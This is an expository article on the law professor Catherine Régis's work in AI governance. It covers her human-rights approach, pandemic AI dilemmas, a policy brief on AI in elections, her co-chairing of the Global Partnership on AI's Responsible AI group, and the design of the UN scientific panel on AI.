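# Catherine Régis on international AI governance and the regulation of AI in health care

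## Régis's career and her human-rights approach to AI

Catherine Régis is a professor of law at Université de Montréal. She works on national and international AI governance and on the law of AI in health care. She starts from human rights, asking which rights an AI system affects, whose they are and who has a legal duty to protect them. She publishes mostly with others, and her recent policy work comes from groups of seven or eight experts on several continents.

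### From health law to AI

Régis studied law in Montréal, Sherbrooke and Toronto and earned a certificate in clinical ethics in Geneva, according to CIFAR's profile *Catherine Régis*. (CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds research and appoints Canada's national AI chairs.) Much of her earlier research dealt with the rules health professionals work under. In one study listed in Mila's profile *Catherine Régis*, she and her co-authors surveyed 267 nurses and physicians in Quebec about the law on working together. Only 30% of the physicians could correctly identify the activity that the law reserves for physicians. Her work on AI often returns to this gap between what rules say and how they are used.

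Régis came to AI through the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018), ten ethical principles that experts drew up with more than 500 citizens. She sat on its scientific committee, and in Taylor & Francis's interview *Inspiring women in AI* (2025) she says her interest in the field began with that work. She later co-chaired an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. From 2021 to 2023 she was an associate vice-rector of her university, in charge of strategic planning and responsible digital innovation. According to IVADO's profile *Catherine Régis*, she became director of social innovation and international policy in January 2024 at IVADO, an AI research consortium that Université de Montréal leads.

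Régis held a Canada Research Chair from 2013 to 2024, according to CIFAR, and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2023. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where she is an associate member, still lists her as Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy. Her 2026 biographies list two chairs: the CIFAR one, now devoted to AI and human rights, and an international one in science diplomacy and global AI governance. Science diplomacy, as she practises it, means training people to bring scientific knowledge into policymaking and negotiation.

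Since December 2024 Régis has also co-directed the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR with Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who is also affiliated with its law faculty. The institute aims to understand and reduce the risks of advanced or misused AI systems, with particular attention to vulnerable communities, according to IVADO's *Catherine Régis is appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). Her appointment gives a lawyer joint charge of research on AI safety, which people often treat as a technical matter separate from human rights law.

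### How a rights analysis runs

According to CIFAR, one aim of Régis's research is to bring human rights into every stage of an AI system's life cycle. A human-rights-based approach means judging and regulating AI by the rights people already have under the law and the duties those rights place on states and, less directly, on companies.

A case from Michigan shows the sequence. AI there led to false accusations of benefit fraud against nearly 40,000 people who had claimed unemployment pay. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues cite the failure in *Governing with AI* (2026), a policy brief on public administration, as a warning about badly planned AI projects. They do not take it apart step by step, but a lawyer using the approach would do so roughly like this:

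1. **Name the right.** The main one is due process. Nobody should lose a benefit or face a penalty without notice and a chance to answer.
2. **Say who holds it.** Each claimant does, individually. A low average error rate would not cancel the wrong done to a person who falls within the error.
3. **Say who owes the duty.** The state agency does, even if a contractor wrote the software.
4. **Test the limit.** Few rights are absolute. A state may restrict most of them if a law authorizes the restriction, the aim is legitimate, and the means are necessary and proportionate to it. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim. A method that accuses tens of thousands of innocent people is hard to call proportionate.
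5. **Provide a remedy.** The claimant needs a way to contest the decision before a human being, to have it reversed and to recover what it cost.

Voluntary ethics principles usually fall well short of this. Lawyers call them soft law, a category that includes declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct that guide behavior but that no court can enforce. A company may adopt a fairness principle and later drop it, and nobody has a legal claim against it. These documents are also very uneven. *Mapping AI ethics* (2024) covers charters and manifestos that range from short, vague position statements to records of democratic debates and impact studies.

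Régis, who helped draft the Montreal Declaration, sees value in soft law. She and Lyse Langlois wrote a chapter on what ethical charters can contribute to later legal developments. JusticIA, a research collective she co-directs, summarizes the chapter in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021). Some principles are easier to turn into law than others. The principle that people should understand decisions about them can become a duty to give reasons, but "AI should be just" cannot become a duty until someone specifies who owes what to whom.

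Regulation by level of risk focuses on an AI system and its intended use, whereas a rights analysis focuses on the person. The best-known risk-based law is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, places heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. Risk classes let developers look up in advance which rules apply, but a product in a low-risk category can still do one person serious harm. In practice the two approaches overlap. The AI Act treats danger to fundamental rights as a kind of risk, and Régis and her co-authors want election rules to be proportionate to the risk they address.

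### What "human-centered" means

*Human-Centered AI* (2024), which Régis edited with Jean-Louis Denis, Maria Axente and Atsuo Kishimoto, has a title that refers to a wider goal than protecting rights. The book starts from the premise that technology-driven approaches alone will not yield AI that improves human experience. Human-centered AI performs well technically and is also designed, used and governed to serve the people it affects. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose interview opens the volume, describes it as technology that helps humans to flourish, according to Laboratory Equipment's *Experts Urge More Human centered AI*.

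The contributors first debate the concept, then examine it in courts, hospitals, universities, farms and workplaces, and finally look at methods. Vicky Charisi and Virginia Dignum, for instance, discuss using regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing a technology before its general release, to protect children's rights. Karine Gentelet and Sarit Mizrahi discuss using citizen participation to put human rights into practice.

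A right sets a minimum standard, and it has a holder and someone who is accountable for respecting it. Flourishing is a broader goal that designers can aim for above that minimum, but it is much harder to define, and nobody can go to court because a recommendation algorithm failed to help them flourish.

In *A review of human-centered AI* (December 2025), Ratan Sarkar praised the range of methods in *Human-Centered AI* and its attempt to move from principle to practice, but criticized its Euro-American focus and limited perspectives from the Global South. The book's contents weaken that criticism a little, since they include a chapter on inequality through the lens of Ubuntu, an African philosophy that locates personhood in relations with others, and one on governance reform in Japan. The criticism still matters more for Régis than for most editors, because human rights are meant to apply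 to everyone, and an account of them developed mainly in Europe and North America is open to suspicion. Her policy briefs draw on a broader group, with authors based in Bogotá, Rio de Janeiro and Seoul, and *Governing with AI* (IVADO, 2026) is available in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin.

### Privacy against solidarity in the pandemic

Nathalie Voarino, then a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, and Régis studied how principles that sound compatible in a declaration can conflict when applied. In a chapter of Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), co-published by UNESCO, they examined the use of AI during COVID-19 against the Montreal Declaration's ten principles.

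Their first dilemma is between privacy and solidarity. The Declaration calls for personal spaces free of surveillance and for people to have extensive control over their own data. It also calls for risks to be shared more fairly among people and generations. Contact-tracing apps and large-scale analysis of movement data might have slowed the virus, protected elderly people and essential workers, and shortened lockdowns, which themselves restricted liberty. Refusing to share the data to protect privacy would have burdened others.

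The other dilemma is between equity and sustainable development. Equity seems to require digital tools for everyone, since the move to online consultations left out many elderly, rural and poor patients. But more devices and data centers mean more emissions, electronic waste, and mining for lithium and rare earths.

Voarino and Régis use the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach instead of ranking the principles. This approach measures development by what people are actually able to do and be, rather than by what they own. It gives two tests for an AI tool, which are whether it opens a real opportunity that people did not have before and whether they are free to use or refuse it.

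Pandemic AI did poorly on the first test. Most systems were at an early stage, many relied on poor data, and the World Health Organization called their impact "modest". Voarino and Régis cite figures showing that a tracing app needed 50% to 70% of a population to use it, and that the French app, after 1.9 million downloads, had sent 14 notifications by August 2020. If the gain in solidarity is that small, it can't justify much loss of privacy. Their rule is therefore that an intrusion on privacy is justified only if it brings a real gain in solidarity for everyone whose privacy it affects. This rule is close to the proportionality test in a rights analysis, though they reach it by different reasoning.

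They redefine equity and sustainability. If sustainable development means that future generations should have at least the capabilities people have now, it becomes part of equity, applied across generations.

They end with four recommendations:

- fund research on a system's limits before deploying it at scale;
- develop tools and policies together with citizens, including marginalized groups;
- consider non-digital options where technology would not increase what people can really do;
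- treat health, environment and digital access as one global problem.

The argument about tracing apps rests mostly on evidence that they performed poorly. If an app had worked very well, but only if everybody had to use it, one of the two tests would have favored the app and the other the freedom to refuse it. The capability approach has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. Its answer to the environmental dilemma is even less complete, since calling sustainability a form of equity does not settle how many tablets a health ministry should buy. Voarino and Régis call their proposal "only a first level of analysis", which seems right. Its best contribution is to make people check whether the benefit exists before they argue about what to sacrifice for it.

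### Elections as a worked case

Régis told Taylor & Francis that she is especially concerned about the risks to democratic institutions. In December 2024, she and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gathered five other experts in Rome for a week to write a brief about one of those risks. The brief came out in February 2025.

Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues (2025) open *AI in the Ballot Box* with examples of AI use in elections. In the six months before Brazil's local elections of October 2024, researchers counted at least 75 cases in which politicians or their supporters used AI to make synthetic images, audio or video. Deepfake pornography targeted five female candidates. In Romania, the foreign intelligence service reported that Russia had spread propaganda and AI-generated content through networks of accounts, and the Constitutional Court annulled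 the first round of the presidential election. In Gabon, shortly before the 2023 vote, recordings surfaced that seemed to show two opposition figures plotting strategy. The president used them to accuse the opposition of inciting an uprising, while the opposition called them an "infamous use of AI". Voters had no good way to tell who was right.

These cases do not prove that AI decides elections. The Romanian case also involved conventional propaganda and some 85,000 cyberattacks, which, according to the brief, Russia "presumably" organized with the help of AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found growing concern about voters' trust but no concrete evidence that AI had changed election outcomes, as Digital Watch reported in *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report*. Whether AI changed an outcome matters less in a rights analysis, because the five Brazilian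 candidates were wronged even if no votes changed.

Several rights are at stake. Citizens have a right to vote and stand in genuine elections, and women have a right to do so on equal terms with men. Everyone has a right to political expression and to privacy, which measures against interference can damage as easily as interference itself. Régis and colleagues expressly name the freedom of political communication and warn that such measures could turn into surveillance or control of political speech. They assign each of their four actions to a different actor.

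| Who must act | What they should do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Ban misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election; make parties label AI-generated material; make platforms label AI-generated political ads and enforce moderation rules | Binding law |
| Political parties | Adopt a code of conduct: no materially misleading content, clear labels, training for staff, a review of their own AI use after the vote | Soft law |
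| Electoral authorities | Set up an independent team, under judicial oversight, to write and rehearse a public response plan | Administrative powers |
| Governments together | Create "International AI Electoral Trustkeepers", experts who help countries detect and counter interference; agree on mutual legal assistance | International cooperation, in a form still open |

Without common rules, each party may feel it must use AI more aggressively because its rivals will. The party codes help if the rivals sign too, and there are precedents. Five Swiss parties made such a commitment in 2023, and European parties endorsed a code for the 2024 European Parliament elections. IVADO has since published a proposed code for parties in Quebec. But the party with the most to gain from breaking a code is the least likely to keep it, so the binding rules matter more.

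Régis and her co-authors want the electoral team to include party representatives, so that all sides see its emergency protocols as fair, and to work between elections as well as during them. The Trustkeepers could grow out of the UN's Electoral Assistance Division or draw on the network of national AI safety institutes. Legal assistance between states matters because an attacker in one country can target voters in another, and prosecutors then need evidence that courts in both countries will accept.

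The limit is the hard part to justify, because a ban on "misleading" content restricts political speech and someone has to decide what misleads. The brief's safeguards are clear definitions, proportionate rules and independent authorities with enough money and technical skill. These are sensible for a country that already has independent authorities, but in Gabon an official body would have had to rule on disputed recordings in the last days of a campaign in which the president was himself a candidate. The brief's favorable example from Pakistan raises the same worry. AI let the party of a jailed opposition leader send voters audio messages despite restrictions on its campaign. A rule that allows honestly labeled synthetic speech would permit such messages, but a hostile government with the power to decide what is "misleading" might still block them.

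Remedies are the least developed part of the brief. It recommends that governments settle who is liable when someone breaks the rules, but doesn't specify what that liability should be. A candidate who finds a pornographic deepfake of herself online a week before the vote needs it removed within hours, and the proposals do more to protect the election than to give her a procedure she can use herself.

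### Public administration

*Governing with AI*, which Régis and Martin-Bariteau wrote with six other experts and published in March 2026, goes further on remedies. Only 35 countries have frameworks for redress for people harmed by government AI systems. Régis and colleagues propose a "Trust Stack" for the public sector with three layers: information (public registers of AI systems, impact assessments, labels), conflict resolution, and oversight by bodies that include civil society and unions. Their model for conflict resolution comes from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a person can lodge an "AI objection". The objection resets an automated decision and sends it to a human official, without putting the person at a procedural disadvantage.

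Human officials may still defer to an algorithm, however. Spanish police followed a risk algorithm's score for gender-based violence in 95% of cases, although the score was meant to be one of several inputs. The brief therefore recommends that governments train staff to notice when a system is likely to fail, and redesign a service around people's needs before automating any of it. In the launch announcement, Régis advised going "slow and steady" while being ambitious from the start.

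### Are rights too general, and do they reach companies?

Rights can rule designs out, but they seldom determine which of the remaining designs to choose, so a designer could fairly complain that they are too general. The right to privacy does not fix how many days a hospital should keep a log file, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a safeguard is proportionate. The usual reply is that rights, unlike voluntary principles, come with courts and decades of decided cases, but these help much less with new problems than with familiar ones such as surveillance. A better reply, which concedes a good part of the objection, is that rights determine who has to justify a design, to whom, and what happens if the justification fails, while the details come from elsewhere. For example, the election brief bases the case for labelling synthetic content on voters' rights, but refers governments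 to scientific research and public input for the label's wording, size, position and timing.

The more serious complaint is that human-rights treaties bind states, not the companies that build AI. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect rights, but the principles are not legally binding. The main answer is that a state's duty to protect people includes protecting them from private actors. A state can turn rights into domestic law that binds companies, as the election brief proposes for platforms. It can also use its purchasing power. Régis and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI jointly, as some did with vaccines, to obtain audit rights and information about training data that a vendor would refuse to a single buyer.

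Both routes need a state that is willing and able to act. The same authors acknowledge that many governments cannot inspect the tools they use to decide who receives welfare, and that small countries have the least bargaining power. Citizens of small countries have the right in law, but their governments cannot compel the company that most affects it to respect it. Joint purchasing would narrow that gap only if larger states took part.

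## Co-chairing the Responsible AI group of the Global Partnership on AI

Large and small states could already work together on AI through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed in 2018. It began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including Canada, France, India, Mexico, the United States and the European Union, according to *About our work, partnerships and governance* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. By 2022 GPAI had 25 members. Its experts carried out AI projects that governments could then use, but it did not negotiate rules.

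### How GPAI worked

The member governments, meeting as a Council, set the priorities. For 2022 these were climate and biodiversity, health (including future pandemics), and the impact of AI on human rights, with a focus on gender equality and inclusion. Experts in four working groups proposed projects to match. The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. A Steering Committee recommended projects and the Council approved them, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. Centers in Montreal and Paris supported the experts, and the Montreal center, CEIMIA, supported the Responsible AI group.

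The Responsible AI group submitted its plan for 2023 at the end of April 2022, so an idea from that spring would normally not reach governments as a finished report until the summit in late 2023.

Governments were free to ignore the group's work. Members nominated some of the experts and others put themselves forward, but all acted independently, and their reports carried a notice that the opinions were not those of GPAI's members. In a ministerial declaration reproduced by the French trade site ActuIA, ministers "welcome" the experts' contributions but only "note" their recommendations, which in diplomatic language does not commit anyone to act on them.

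### What Régis did

Régis had belonged to the Responsible AI group since its creation. On January 27, 2022, Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) announced that she would co-chair it until 2024 with Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne University. Some biographies of Régis date her term from 2021 to 2023, while others give two years from 2022. The announcement supports the later dates, as does the group's previous annual report (GPAI, 2021), published in November 2021 and signed by Chatila and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila.

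In an interview with Mila, Régis described the job as providing leadership in the group and in GPAI, suggesting new projects, leading plenary meetings, handling the composition of sub-groups and publicizing progress. She said she had stayed on because she saw room for improvement, above all in governance, equity and diversity.

The co-chairs mostly organized and represented the group. Other experts led the projects and wrote the reports, though Chatila co-led one of the four projects that ran in 2022. Régis led none of them. Credit for the findings therefore belongs to the project teams, but the co-chairs can take some credit for choosing the projects and keeping the group productive.

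In GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), Régis and Chatila counted 64 experts in the group from 25 countries, up from 35 experts from 20 countries a year earlier. The 64 included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, but only 10% came from industry, while 65% came from science. Women made up 40% of the group. The co-chairs wanted more members from the Global South, and none of the 25 countries was in Africa. The group's later membership list includes experts from Senegal's virtual university and from Research ICT Africa.

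When Mila announced her appointment, Régis named respect for human rights as one of the priorities for 2022. The four projects she inherited covered climate, drug discovery, pandemics and social media, and only the last had much to do with rights. Rights featured more in the next work plan. By November 2023 the group had published a report on gender equality and diversity in AI, based partly on conversations with marginalized people, and the co-chairs' report for that year listed health systems and respect for human rights among four priorities. It is hard to tell how much of this was Régis's doing, because the Council had also made human rights a priority and any expert could propose a project.

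### Climate, medicines and pandemics

The climate project, which Chatila led with Nicolas Miailhe and Lee Tiedrich, gave governments about 50 recommendations in 2021. In 2022 it worked with the OECD on measuring AI's environmental footprint. Their framework separates the direct effects of computing (energy, water, raw materials), which are mostly harmful, from the indirect effects of what people use AI for, which can help or harm the environment. For example, a smart electricity grid reduces emissions, while an application that makes people consume more increases them. The report found that standards for measuring these effects were missing, and that it was hard to separate computing done for AI from other computing. The team also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies that want to use AI to cut emissions.

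Bengio and Alice Oh, a computer scientist in South Korea, led the project on drug discovery. It started from a market failure in which some medicines, such as new antibiotics, matter greatly to public health but do not earn enough to attract companies. The team recommended that governments fund open research on AI for such drugs, pay for turning academic prototypes into industrial tools, and offer financial incentives for clinical trials that firms would not otherwise run. An international non-profit organization would coordinate the effort and help make the resulting drugs cheap in poorer countries. When the team took these ideas to industry and health agencies, people there liked open data in principle but said that existing datasets were often unsuitable, so firms built their own. The team also heard that the Global South often contributes data without sharing in the benefits.

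The pandemic project came from a separate GPAI subgroup, which joined the Responsible AI group in February 2022. Its experts first catalogued AI tools for fighting COVID-19. They then began to combine models from several countries to estimate how well measures such as masks, testing and border controls work, alone and together. In 2022, this work was still limited to a workshop and a plan.

### The social media project

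The project on social media got the furthest in negotiating with a company and best shows what the group could and could not do. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, led it with Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. They asked whether the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media push users towards terrorist and violent extremist content.

The way recommender systems learn is a reason to suspect it. A system learns from how a user responds to posts it has chosen itself, so it may keep reinforcing its existing model of the user and offer an ever narrower range of material. People also tend to share posts that express moral outrage, attack an opposing group or contain falsehoods. If each update of the system picks up a little of that tendency, the feed could drift towards extremes.

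*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) explains why outsiders cannot determine how a recommender system affects its users. Researchers can record what volunteers see in their browsers, or send robot accounts onto a platform, but they cannot change the algorithm for real users and observe the effect. Companies routinely do this in A/B tests, giving different versions of a system to different groups of users and comparing their behavior. Because the groups differ only in the version they get, a difference in behavior must come from the system.

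They therefore proposed that outside researchers and a company run a "fact-finding study" together, in three phases:

1. **Design.** Researchers and company engineers agree on the exact question and method, lawyers check users' privacy and the company's trade secrets, and management approves.
2. **Implementation.** The company runs the study while outside researchers, bound by non-disclosure agreements, check that it follows the design. The partners register the hypothesis beforehand, so that the company cannot report only the results it likes.
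3. **Publication.** Both sides publish a scientific paper with aggregate results and no personal data.

Measurement is difficult because platforms delete terrorist content as soon as they identify it, which leaves little to count in a live experiment. Knott and colleagues suggest either examining the logs of old experiments, which may still contain posts that moderators caught only later, or counting related material such as hate speech.

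Twitter's researchers had already shown that this type of study was possible by comparing users who had an algorithmic feed with users who saw posts in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country studied except Germany. But it generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderates, which is some evidence against the fear that led to the GPAI project. Knott and colleagues reply that an average can hide a small minority of users who do move towards extremes. That possibility is a good reason to run their study, but it isn't evidence that such a minority exists.

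New Zealand's government, which had worked closely with Twitter since a terrorist livestreamed his 2019 attack on two Christchurch mosques, put the team in touch with the company. The team met Twitter's machine-learning ethics staff, while the co-leads of the Responsible AI group, presumably Régis and Chatila, dealt with the company's senior policy directors. Twitter informally offered to run the study but wanted to connect it to new privacy technology from OpenMined, an open-source community, and that discussion lapsed.

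The idea had more success in international forums. A working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded, recommended the study to companies as one of three pilots. The governments of the United States and New Zealand then announced a scheme with Twitter and Microsoft to test OpenMined's technology. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter became public just as the GPAI report was going to press in November 2022. By then, the team had a careful design and several influential supporters, but no company had run the study and the original question was still unanswered.

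The team based its recommendations on this experience. Companies had sent lawyers and policy staff to the meetings, but Knott and colleagues wanted the engineers, who know what tests are feasible. They wanted talks to focus on specific pilots without waiting for the privacy technology, since Twitter had done its own study without it. They also suggested that an independent regulator coordinate the pilots. They thought the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, might be broad enough for a regulator to demand such a study.

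GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* credits the organization's 2023 work on social media with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process for advanced AI, but doesn't name a provision that changed. The claim is plausible, because in July 2023 the group's experts argued that developers should have to supply a means of detecting a model's output before releasing the model, and the AI Act requires AI-generated content to be detectable. But many others were asking for the same thing, and GPAI had an interest in claiming credit.

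### Expertise without power

Most governments could never assemble such a group themselves, which is the main argument for a body like GPAI. A ministry in Slovenia or New Zealand can't call on dozens of specialists in machine learning, law and public health, but through GPAI membership it could read their work and help choose their topics. Members could not edit the conclusions. The experts could also make far more detailed proposals than a diplomatic text allows, down to which log files a researcher should look at.

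The social media project shows this weakness just as clearly. When Twitter stopped talking, nobody in GPAI could make it continue. In a rights analysis, a GPAI recommendation creates no duty or remedy. It is weaker even than most soft law, because governments adopt declarations but only received these reports.

Knott and colleagues wrote that after a first year of research they had spent the second "lobbying" for their proposal, although GPAI had chosen them for their technical knowledge and lobbying takes other skills. They asked for government delegates to take part regularly in projects. Similarly, the main recommendation of GPAI's wider body of experts in 2022 was that each member government "adopt" projects by joining the team or paying for the next stage. A few did, but uptake depended on an official finding a use for the work. The United Kingdom funded a catalogue of data for reaching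 net-zero emissions, and the city of Toulouse became a partner in work on sustainable transport.

According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), the American members asked the experts to set aside their planned activities and quickly analyze how generative AI would add to existing challenges. In January 2023 the experts' chair called together the support centers and the working groups' co-chairs, and proposed a "Townhall" on the subject. The chair explained that the experts could react only because she had a direct relationship with one of the members.

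A stronger GPAI is not the obvious remedy, because governments would probably have controlled the experts much more tightly if the results had been binding, and some would not have joined. A better arrangement is for independent experts to design the test and a regulator with legal powers to order it, which is roughly the arrangement the social media team arrived at. This works only where there is such a regulator, and many GPAI members did not have one.

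### The merger with the OECD

GPAI's experts and a separate network of AI experts at the OECD had been working on overlapping subjects, partly for the same governments. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, the two organizations announced that they would join forces. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and included 44 countries on six continents, according to the OECD (2024). In the formal proposal, GPAI (2024) gave lower costs and less duplication among the reasons.

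All members take part on an equal footing, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The New Delhi ministerial declaration (GPAI, 2024) provided for merging the two sets of experts into one community. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure and budgeting, as the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* sets out.

The merger brings experts closer to governments, as they had asked, but it may reduce their freedom. The OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, which archives the old group's reports, explains that members did not have to approve them because the experts had planned them before the merger. This implies that members can expect a say over later reports. Their approval would make a report harder to ignore but could also make it blander. The merger did not add binding power, since the OECD's AI principles are themselves soft law.

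By then, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Amir Banifatemi of the XPRIZE foundation had succeeded Régis and Chatila as co-chairs. Régis stayed in the group as an expert. The OECD also lists her in its expert group on AI risk and accountability.

In 2026 the expert community has more than 240 members, and centers in Canada, France and Japan support it with money from their own governments. The centers are running nine projects, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One helps public bodies share their data responsibly, another links laboratories that study AI in the workplace, and a new one develops datasets and models for more languages and cultures. The centers also run workshops in which experts help a government or organization with a specific AI problem. Most of this work is practical assistance, with less of the broad advice to governments that filled the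 2021 and 2022 reports.

The project "Scaling responsible AI solutions" comes directly from the Responsible AI group of Régis's time. It pairs teams that are building AI systems with experienced mentors, who help them apply responsible-AI principles as they expand. The project published its first report in December 2023 and opened applications for a third international cohort in 2025. It may have lasted because it doesn't depend on governments adopting its recommendations or platforms opening their data.

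## Work with UNESCO and on the UN's scientific panel on AI

Régis has also worked with several United Nations bodies. In 2022 she held a fellowship in science diplomacy at UNITAR, the UN's training institute, as a trainee rather than an adviser. According to her IVADO biography, she has served since 2024 on the technical committee of a program on AI and the rule of law at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

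The program deals with how AI affects the work of courts. Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* reports that UNESCO official Tawfik Jelassi, speaking at the launch of guidelines for courts that use AI, said UNESCO had already trained 36,000 judges and prosecutors in 160 countries on free expression and the safety of journalists. The subject suits Régis, a lawyer who wants people to be able to contest automated decisions, because contesting a decision does little good if the judge cannot question the system's output.

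Régis, Benjamin Prud'homme and Golnoosh Farnadi edited *Missing Links in AI Governance*, which includes Régis's chapter with Voarino on AI and pandemics. The book has 18 articles by academics, policymakers and members of civil society. Mila and UNESCO launched it in March 2023, and Mila (2023) presented it as a response to the urgent need for rules on AI.

She also co-authored a white paper on AI and cities for Mila and UN-Habitat, the UN program on towns and cities, according to her speaker profile for Science Summit 2024. Her biography lists a practical guide to AI for municipalities (2025) among her contributions at IVADO.

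Régis's fullest public comments on the UN are about the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. She wrote about how to design the panel before it existed and assessed the design once governments had agreed on it. She is not one of the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* list.

### The design problem

A scientific panel that advises governments has to be independent enough for people to trust it and close enough to governments for them to use its work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that findings lose credibility if governments can shape them, but scientists who work in complete isolation may answer questions that no government is asking. GPAI's experts had much of this independence, but governments were free to ignore their reports.

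The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by dividing the work. Governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved. But each round of assessment takes six to seven years, longer than ChatGPT had existed when the AI panel published its first report. The approval sessions have also become more difficult as climate science has become more political.

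A scientific panel on AI also has to decide how to involve companies, which fund much of the research and know the most about the leading systems. The panel would miss a lot without their scientists, but including them creates conflicts of interest. In a policy brief for United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) recommend that bodies of this kind use private-sector insights in ways that avoid such conflicts. They also want these bodies to produce work that applies directly to decisions without prescribing policy.

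### Mila's paper and a rival design

A temporary UN advisory body, of which Régis was not a member, proposed a scientific panel in 2024. That September, the General Assembly committed to creating one as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Mila held a roundtable on options for the panel in January 2025 and published a policy paper, *The Development of the UN Scientific Panel on AI*, in March. According to Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion*, the paper's recommendations were meant to secure the panel's scientific independence, legitimacy and policy relevance. Régis's biography lists the paper among her publications but does not describe her role in it. The paper grew out of the roundtable and consultations with several experts, so its proposals can't be credited to her alone.

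The three aims are hard to reconcile. Independence is easiest to protect if states have no say over the experts or the text. Legitimacy requires states, including those with no AI industry, to accept the panel as theirs too. For the work to be relevant, someone must tell the scientists which decisions governments are about to make.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested giving states a limited power over the final text. They were responding to a negotiating draft of March 19, 2025, which proposed an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. They wanted to replace this committee with a council of 40 member states elected by the General Assembly. The council would approve the annual report and the experts nominated by the UN Secretary-General.

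Morse and colleagues' voting rule protects the experts' text. A state that disliked a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. They chose this rule over the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report leaves little time for negotiation. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its 35-state board, as a precedent in another highly technical field.

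The two-thirds rule would also apply to the report as a whole, which is a weakness because 14 states could block its approval. Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries on the council, since the panel would lack credibility without them, but those countries have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding about their companies. However, ministries would probably give more attention to a report that 27 governments had approved than to one they had only received.

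Others wanted different things from the panel. The business organization ICC (2025) asked negotiators to state clearly that the panel would do no new research. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University in Sweden, wanted the panel to make recommendations to governments, even when governments had not asked for them.

### Régis's assessment in September 2025

The General Assembly created the panel on August 26, 2025. Just over three weeks later, Régis spoke about it at a workshop in Montreal that she had organized with Angeliki Kerasidou of Oxford and Célia Zolynski of Paris 1. The summary in IVADO's *Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation* links the talk to one of her central concerns, how to connect science and policymaking. She argued that science can be a way to influence policy where governments have little interest in regulation.

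Régis saw likely trade-offs between scientific rigor and quick responses to policymakers, and between timely reports and broad participation. Including more reviewers, languages and regions makes a report better and fairer but delays it.

She drew lessons from two earlier efforts, the IPCC and the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which assesses general-purpose AI and has a mandate from about 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. In her view, both efforts show that scientists can influence global governance, despite some weaknesses. The IPCC is the stronger example because its reports have informed climate negotiations for decades. The first full AI safety report had been out for only eight months when she spoke, too short a time to tell whether it had changed what governments do.

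Régis also drew on academic research into the use of international norms, including scientific content, to exert influence, and into "epistemic communities", networks of experts whom governments turn to when they are unsure what to do. A third subject was the "hollow multilateralism" that autocratic governments build, which roughly means keeping up the forms of international cooperation without the substance. A panel that cannot bind anyone is open to this because a government can praise it and send delegates to its events without changing anything at home.

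Régis regretted that the panel's mandate excludes military AI and spoke of the international community's apparent "powerlessness" on the issue. This is a large omission from a human-rights point of view, because autonomous weapons put the right to life at risk.

Régis thought the panel held considerable promise and could give multilateral institutions a success they badly need. But she said it was still unclear how the UN would judge candidates' expertise and manage conflicts of interest, and how the panel would consult companies and civil society and deal with politicians.

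### What governments built

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) settled some of these points and left others to the panel. The resolution created a single body of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no council of states above them. The criteria for members include "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

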